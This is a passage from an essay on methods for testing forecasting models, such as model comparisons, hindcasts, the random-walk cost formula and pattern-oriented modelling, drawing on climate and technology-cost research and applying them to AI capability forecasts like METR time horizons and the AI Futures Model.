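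Pindyck found a third weak point in the physics of feedback. If doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by λ₀ without feedbacks, the full warming is

λ₀ ÷ (1 − f)

where f is the strength of the feedbacks. Taking λ₀ as 1.2°C, an f of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Equal steps in f have growing effects on the answer, so a modest uncertainty about a strong feedback becomes a large uncertainty about the result. AI models in which AI speeds up AI research have the same property.

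Modellers often respond to uncertain parameters by drawing thousands of random values for each. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes Pindyck's objection that economists don't know the right equations either, let alone the right probability distributions. He thought a simple sensitivity analysis would be more informative and transparent than random draws. In the AI 2027 simulations, random draws didn't address uncertainty about the equations, because none of the thousands of runs included diminishing returns to research.

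Pindyck proposed asking economists and climate scientists for plausible probabilities of a catastrophe and plausible sizes for its impact. This makes the judgement visible but doesn't supply better evidence. He did not think ignorance justified inaction, and he compared cutting emissions to buying insurance.

### Replies from the modellers

Many climate modellers don't use a damage function. They start from a target, such as limiting warming to 2°C, and use a detailed model of energy and land to find the cheapest way of meeting it. *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation* (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021) surveys how modellers test these "process-based" IAMs. The survey explicitly excludes DICE and similar models, so it doesn't address Pindyck's criticism about damages. Discounting also remains a problem, and the survey lists it among the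 assumptions that strongly influence results.

Climate-policy, energy, technology-cost and agent-based modellers describe six methods for checking assumptions. Three are familiar from AI forecasting: hindcasts, checks of near-term projections, and sensitivity analysis. The other three are testing a model against "stylised facts", building simplified versions of complex models, and comparing different models.

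A stylised fact is a broad pattern that holds across many places and periods, such as households switching from traditional fuels to electricity as incomes rise. Researchers have tested integrated assessment models (IAMs) against some of these patterns, and the models have mostly reproduced them. A long-term model can pass such a test without matching every recession, but researchers have no standard way to decide whether the modelled and observed patterns are similar enough. When a model fails, they also find it hard to identify the faulty part.

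A model can match observations even if its assumptions are wrong. Wilson and colleagues cite a transport model in which several combinations of parameters reproduced the historical demand for energy. They also describe how IAM projections of emissions were first too high, because of the Asian financial crisis and Russia's long transition, and then too low, because China burned so much coal. The 2008 financial crisis later brought emissions back towards the projections, so anyone who checked only then would have mistaken the effect of an unpredicted recession for accuracy in the models.

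Simplified models help to show which complications matter. Researchers ran one called SIMPLE, which includes only the main causes of change in the world's cropland, over the period from 1961 to 2006. It reproduced the global trends in area, yield, production and price reasonably well, which supported the basic account of land use inside larger models. If a simple AI model and a complex one forecast the same date, the extra equations aren't producing it. If the dates differ, the modeller can add the complications to the simple model one at a time to find which ones change the date.

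### Running rival models on the same inputs

Comparing models is the oldest of these practices. The US-based Energy Modeling Forum began organising comparisons in 1976. The organisers set shared assumptions, such as population growth or a carbon tax, and each team runs its own model with them. The remaining differences in results come mainly from the models' equations.

The small time-horizon model shows why this is useful. One team assumes a constant doubling time and a required horizon of 2,000 hours. Another assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a required horizon of 20,000 hours. Both start from a horizon of five hours and a first doubling of seven months.

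| Equation | 2,000 hours required | 20,000 hours required |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doublings | 60.5 months | 83.8 months |
| Doublings that shorten by 10% | 41.8 months | 50.2 months |

The teams' published forecasts would be 60.5 and 50.2 months, about ten months apart. With the same inputs, their equations give forecasts almost 19 or almost 34 months apart, depending on which requirement both use. The published gap is smaller because the teams' different requirements partly offset the difference between their equations.

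Such an exercise is harder to run with real models because an assumption that is an input to one model may be an output of another, so some teams can't adopt it without changing their equations. Wilson and colleagues also warn that teams may tune their models to fit the common scenario, imitate one another's methods or drop results that look odd. The range of answers can then narrow even though no one has learned more about the world.

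### When agreement is weak evidence

Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* examines the largest collection of this kind. Modelling teams submitted more than 2,000 global emission scenarios for the IPCC's sixth assessment, and nearly 1,700 passed basic checks. They came from only about two dozen integrated assessment models (IAMs). The IPCC set no limit on submissions, so some model families supplied far more scenarios than others.

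The IAMs also developed from some of the same earlier models and share parts of their design. Nappo therefore argues that neither the average scenario nor the range containing the middle half of the scenarios has a probabilistic meaning. If one team submitted its scenarios twice, the average would move towards that team's view without any new evidence. The formula that reduced 15 correlated predictions to about two independent ones also applies to models with common assumptions.

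Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the modellers were looking for exceptions. In the IPCC's collection, no scenario that limited warming to 1.5°C had emissions peaking after 2025. Many teams had explored delayed action, so the lack of a later peak is some evidence that meeting the target required early cuts. That evidence still depends on what the models allow, and they could all omit the same solution.

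Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society tend to share beliefs about history and technology, including the belief that long-run exponential progress will continue. Sceptics are more varied and are united mainly by their doubt that AI will transform society. If several forecasters who expect this transformation each build a model that extends an exponential trend, their agreement on an early date comes partly from beliefs they already shared.

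An AI comparison would therefore need some teams with different starting beliefs. Each team could run its model with METR's trend, with a slower trend and with a slowdown in compute growth. The organisers could then ask every team for the most plausible change to its equations that would delay the milestone by ten years, and for one that would bring it forward. This would show which results the teams still agree on after seriously trying to change them.

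### Two decades of underestimating solar power

Solar power forecasts are the clearest example of an error that persisted despite regular updates. In 2010, the central scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015. Annual installations grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 140 in 2020, but for much of that decade, successive IEA outlooks projected that they would stay near their latest level.

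IAM cost projections had a similar error. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 IAM projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80%, compared with 23% for the average projection and less than half for the fastest.

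In the IEA's defence, its central scenario included only policies that governments had adopted or announced, and was not meant to forecast what they would do next. That explains part of the gap, since governments kept adding support for solar. But Wilson and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison in which IAMs also underestimated the growth of renewables when they assumed policies strict enough to limit warming to 2°C, so the models were also partly at fault.

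Modellers had limited how fast solar could expand and how cheap it could become. Nappo describes how critics gradually drew attention to such limits. The two limits reinforced each other, because few panels get built in a model if they are expensive, and if panels get cheaper with production, building few keeps them expensive.

Yearly updates didn't remove the error because they used new data to correct the starting level of installations but not the assumed growth. Suppose that installations grow about 23% a year, as they did in 2010–2020, and that every new outlook starts from the latest figure but assumes no further growth. The first year of each outlook looks reasonable, but after five years installations are 2.9 times as high as it projected. This error can recur in every outlook for as long as the modeller keeps the same growth assumption.

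To find such an error, a forecaster has to keep every edition and compare forecasts made the same distance ahead, such as three years. If they keep missing in the same direction, the model has a fault that new starting values can't fix. A consistent forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable, but readers of the solar outlooks could have predicted that the next one would be higher.

AI revenue forecasts may show the same pattern. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts for 2025 were far too low, and Cotra's median for 2026 will probably be too low as well. Two years are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to justify checking revenue forecasts separately each year instead of only updating their starting point.

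### One rule tested on 53 technologies

Researchers who forecast technology costs can test a method on the cost histories of many technologies. For *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and used the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement.

Their model is a random walk with drift:

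log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The shocks have a typical size σ, and each one permanently shifts the path. With an ordinary trend line, a good year is only a temporary departure, and the forecast returns to the line. If an AI system performs far above METR's trend, a forecaster using a random walk starts from the new result, while one using the fitted line starts from the lower point on the line.

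To forecast k years ahead, Farmer and Lafond measure the average change over the last m years and extend it. The expected squared error is approximately

σ² × (k + k²/m)

The k term comes from future shocks, which add up each year. The k²/m term comes from estimating the drift from limited data, since the effect of a small mistake in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. The table gives the result for m = 6.

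| Years ahead (k) | Variance, k + k²/6 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 σ² | 1.08 σ |
| 3 | 4.5 σ² | 2.12 σ |
| 6 | 12 σ² | 3.46 σ |

When a forecaster estimates the drift from six yearly changes, uncertainty about the drift adds as much to the error of a six-year forecast as all the future shocks together. For solar panels, μ is about −0.10 and σ about 0.15, so such a forecast has a central estimate of a 45% fall and a 95% range from an 80% fall to a 52% rise. This range is too narrow if the forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same six changes, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.67.

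Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. At each past date, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Because many of these overlapped and so were not independent, Farmer and Lafond generated artificial cost histories from their model, ran the same forecasts on them, and checked whether the errors on the real data looked like those on the artificial data.

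Forecast errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the simple formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula treats each shock as independent, but costs that fall unusually fast in one year tend to do so in the next. Adding this correlation made the forecast ranges consistent with the historical record. Farmer and Lafond chose the correlation's strength partly to match those same errors, so the agreement is not a completely independent test.

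They also selected technologies with hindsight. They excluded 13 whose improvement was not significant over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at an earlier date wouldn't have known which ones to exclude. The method has a good record for technologies that keep improving, but a less certain one for predicting whether a new technology will be among them.

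### Does time or production lower costs?

Forecasters can also predict costs with Wright's law, under which each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by a fixed percentage. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In 2013, Béla Nagy and three colleagues compared these and four other rules on 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019), a study of how technologies evolve together, quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. They also found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily with the forecast horizon, at about 2.5% a year.

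The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost also falls by about 11% every year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better, and that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Comparing the two laws' forecasts is therefore a poor way to check either one.

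AI forecasters have the same choice between calendar time, which METR uses, and effective compute, which the AI Futures Model uses. Effective compute has risen along with calendar time, so past data barely distinguish the two, and the forecaster has to decide which is the cause. If compute growth slows, a calendar-time model will predict no change in the rate of progress, while a compute-based model will predict slower progress.

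The decision has practical consequences in energy too. Way and colleagues used such cost forecasts, which they say were validated on more than 50 technologies, to compare three futures for the world's energy system. They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. These savings depend on greater production causing lower costs. If costs fall mainly with time, building solar panels faster brings less benefit. *Crystal ball to foresee energy technology progress?* (2022), a commentary in the same issue of *Joule*, credits the work with reopening the debate about probabilistic forecasts in energy models.

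### Conditions that AI capability data do not meet

A dollar per watt means the same thing every year, apart from inflation. Farmer and Lafond admit that other cost records are less consistent, since a modern television is a better product than an old one. METR's time horizon is a less stable unit than dollars per watt, because a new selection of tasks can lengthen some systems' horizons and shorten others', as the January suite did.

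The method also requires each technology's drift and volatility to stay roughly constant. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested, which suggests that costs met this condition fairly well. METR's doubling time shortened sharply after 2023, and many AI forecasters expect further acceleration because AI will do more of the research. That acceleration, the most important event in their forecasts, would violate the formula's assumption of constant drift.

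AI forecasters also lack many long histories to pool. Benchmarks use different scales and saturate within a few years, and the same new models shift scores on most of them, so six benchmarks provide less independent evidence than six technologies would. A random-walk model would also treat the large measurement errors in METR's time-horizon estimates as lasting changes in ability.

Short records alone are less of an obstacle, as the 20-year hindcasts from a few years of data show. A forecaster could still use the formula to set a minimum for the uncertainty in a trend. If horizons double three times a year with a yearly scatter of half a doubling, six years of data give an 80% range for three years ahead that is 2.7 doublings wide, or about 11 months at that pace. Lifland's range for the required horizon in the AI 2027 model covered almost 14 doublings, so most of the uncertainty would remain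 even with better statistics on the trend.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the usual way of fitting S-curves to the spread of technologies, and proposes a method that draws on regularities across past cases. Forecasters can't determine an AI benchmark's ceiling from a short data series. A similar method might help them estimate it, if they first collected enough saturated benchmarks to learn from.

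### Matching several patterns with one set of parameters

Agent-based modellers simulate individuals, such as animals or companies, and observe what emerges from their behaviour. Their models have many parameters that nobody can measure directly, so a modeller can reproduce almost any single curve by adjusting them.

The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues described a method they called pattern-oriented modelling in a 2005 *Science* article. The modeller chooses several patterns observed at different scales, runs the model with many combinations of parameters, and keeps only the combinations that reproduce all the patterns. If none do, the modeller changes the model's structure. The modeller then checks whether the remaining versions can predict something that was not used to select them.

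One example is a model of natural beech forests, designed to reproduce both the mosaic of patches seen from above and the layers of trees seen from the side. The model also gave realistic results for the ages of the tallest trees and the positions of very old ones, although its makers had not used either to build it.

Several weak patterns can together rule out most parameter combinations. Suppose that 2,000 out of 10,000 combinations match any one pattern. If the patterns are independent, only 16 combinations match four of them. The modeller has to decide in advance how close a match must be, because otherwise they can loosen the limits until a favourite version passes. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, considers the failure to state such criteria the most common problem in validating ecological models.

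An AI model could face this test with time horizons, R&D uplift, compute and revenue. A simplified version might use two equations:

effective-compute doublings a year = compute doublings + uplift × software doublings without AI

horizon doublings a year = 0.9 × effective-compute doublings

If training compute doubles 2.2 times a year, two very different settings produce the same trends:

| | Little help from AI | Much help from AI |
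|---|---|---|
| R&D uplift | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| Software doublings a year without AI | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| Growth of effective compute | 10.7-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 119 days | 119 days |

Data on horizons and compute can't distinguish the two settings, but a measurement of uplift could. In the second setting, AI already speeds up its own development a lot, and human researchers alone would make slower progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic currently favours the second setting, while its study of software developers is closer to the first, so a fair test would have to accept a wide range of uplift values.

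Uplift measurements can also provide evidence about the required horizon, which horizon measurements alone cannot. In the AI Futures Model, a low required horizon implies that AI should already be doing a large share of coding and noticeably speeding up research, while a very high one implies that today's uplift should be small. This inference depends on the assumed shape of the model's automation curve, but having to match both uplift and horizon measurements leaves the model's authors less freedom to choose the required horizon.

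Revenue helps check whether benchmark gains turn into useful work. The leading companies' rapid revenue growth during 2026 would be hard to explain if AI had improved only on tests. The check is loose because revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers adopt a product. The four patterns also aren't fully independent, since revenue pays for compute and compute raises horizons. To compensate, a modeller could fit a model to the American companies' record and then test whether it predicts the horizons of Chinese developers, who had less compute.

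The AI Futures Project has come close to this method. It uses horizons, coding uplift and revenue as alternatives, so no single set of parameters has to match all three. It came closer to what Grimm and colleagues advise when it filtered simulations in November 2026 and looked for a fault in the model because so few runs passed. But it filtered on uplift alone, so the runs that passed did not also have to match compute and revenue.

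### Which of these practices AI forecasters have used

| Practice | Fault it can reveal | Use in published AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Running rival models on common inputs | Disagreements between equations that different inputs hide | No regular comparison between teams by early 2026, according to the RAND review |
| Building a simple model beside a complex one | Complications that produce the result | Yes, in the AI Futures Project's coding-uplift model of August 2026 |
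| Scoring every past edition at the same distance ahead | An error that survives each update | Partly; the AI Futures Project publishes its old dates and grades *AI 2027*, but has few editions to compare |
| Pooling hindcasts from many histories | Forecast ranges that are too narrow | Partly; Pimpale and colleagues tested six benchmarks over short periods |
| Matching several patterns with one set of parameters | Errors that cancel out in a single series | Partly; the AI Futures Project filtered its simulations on uplift alone |
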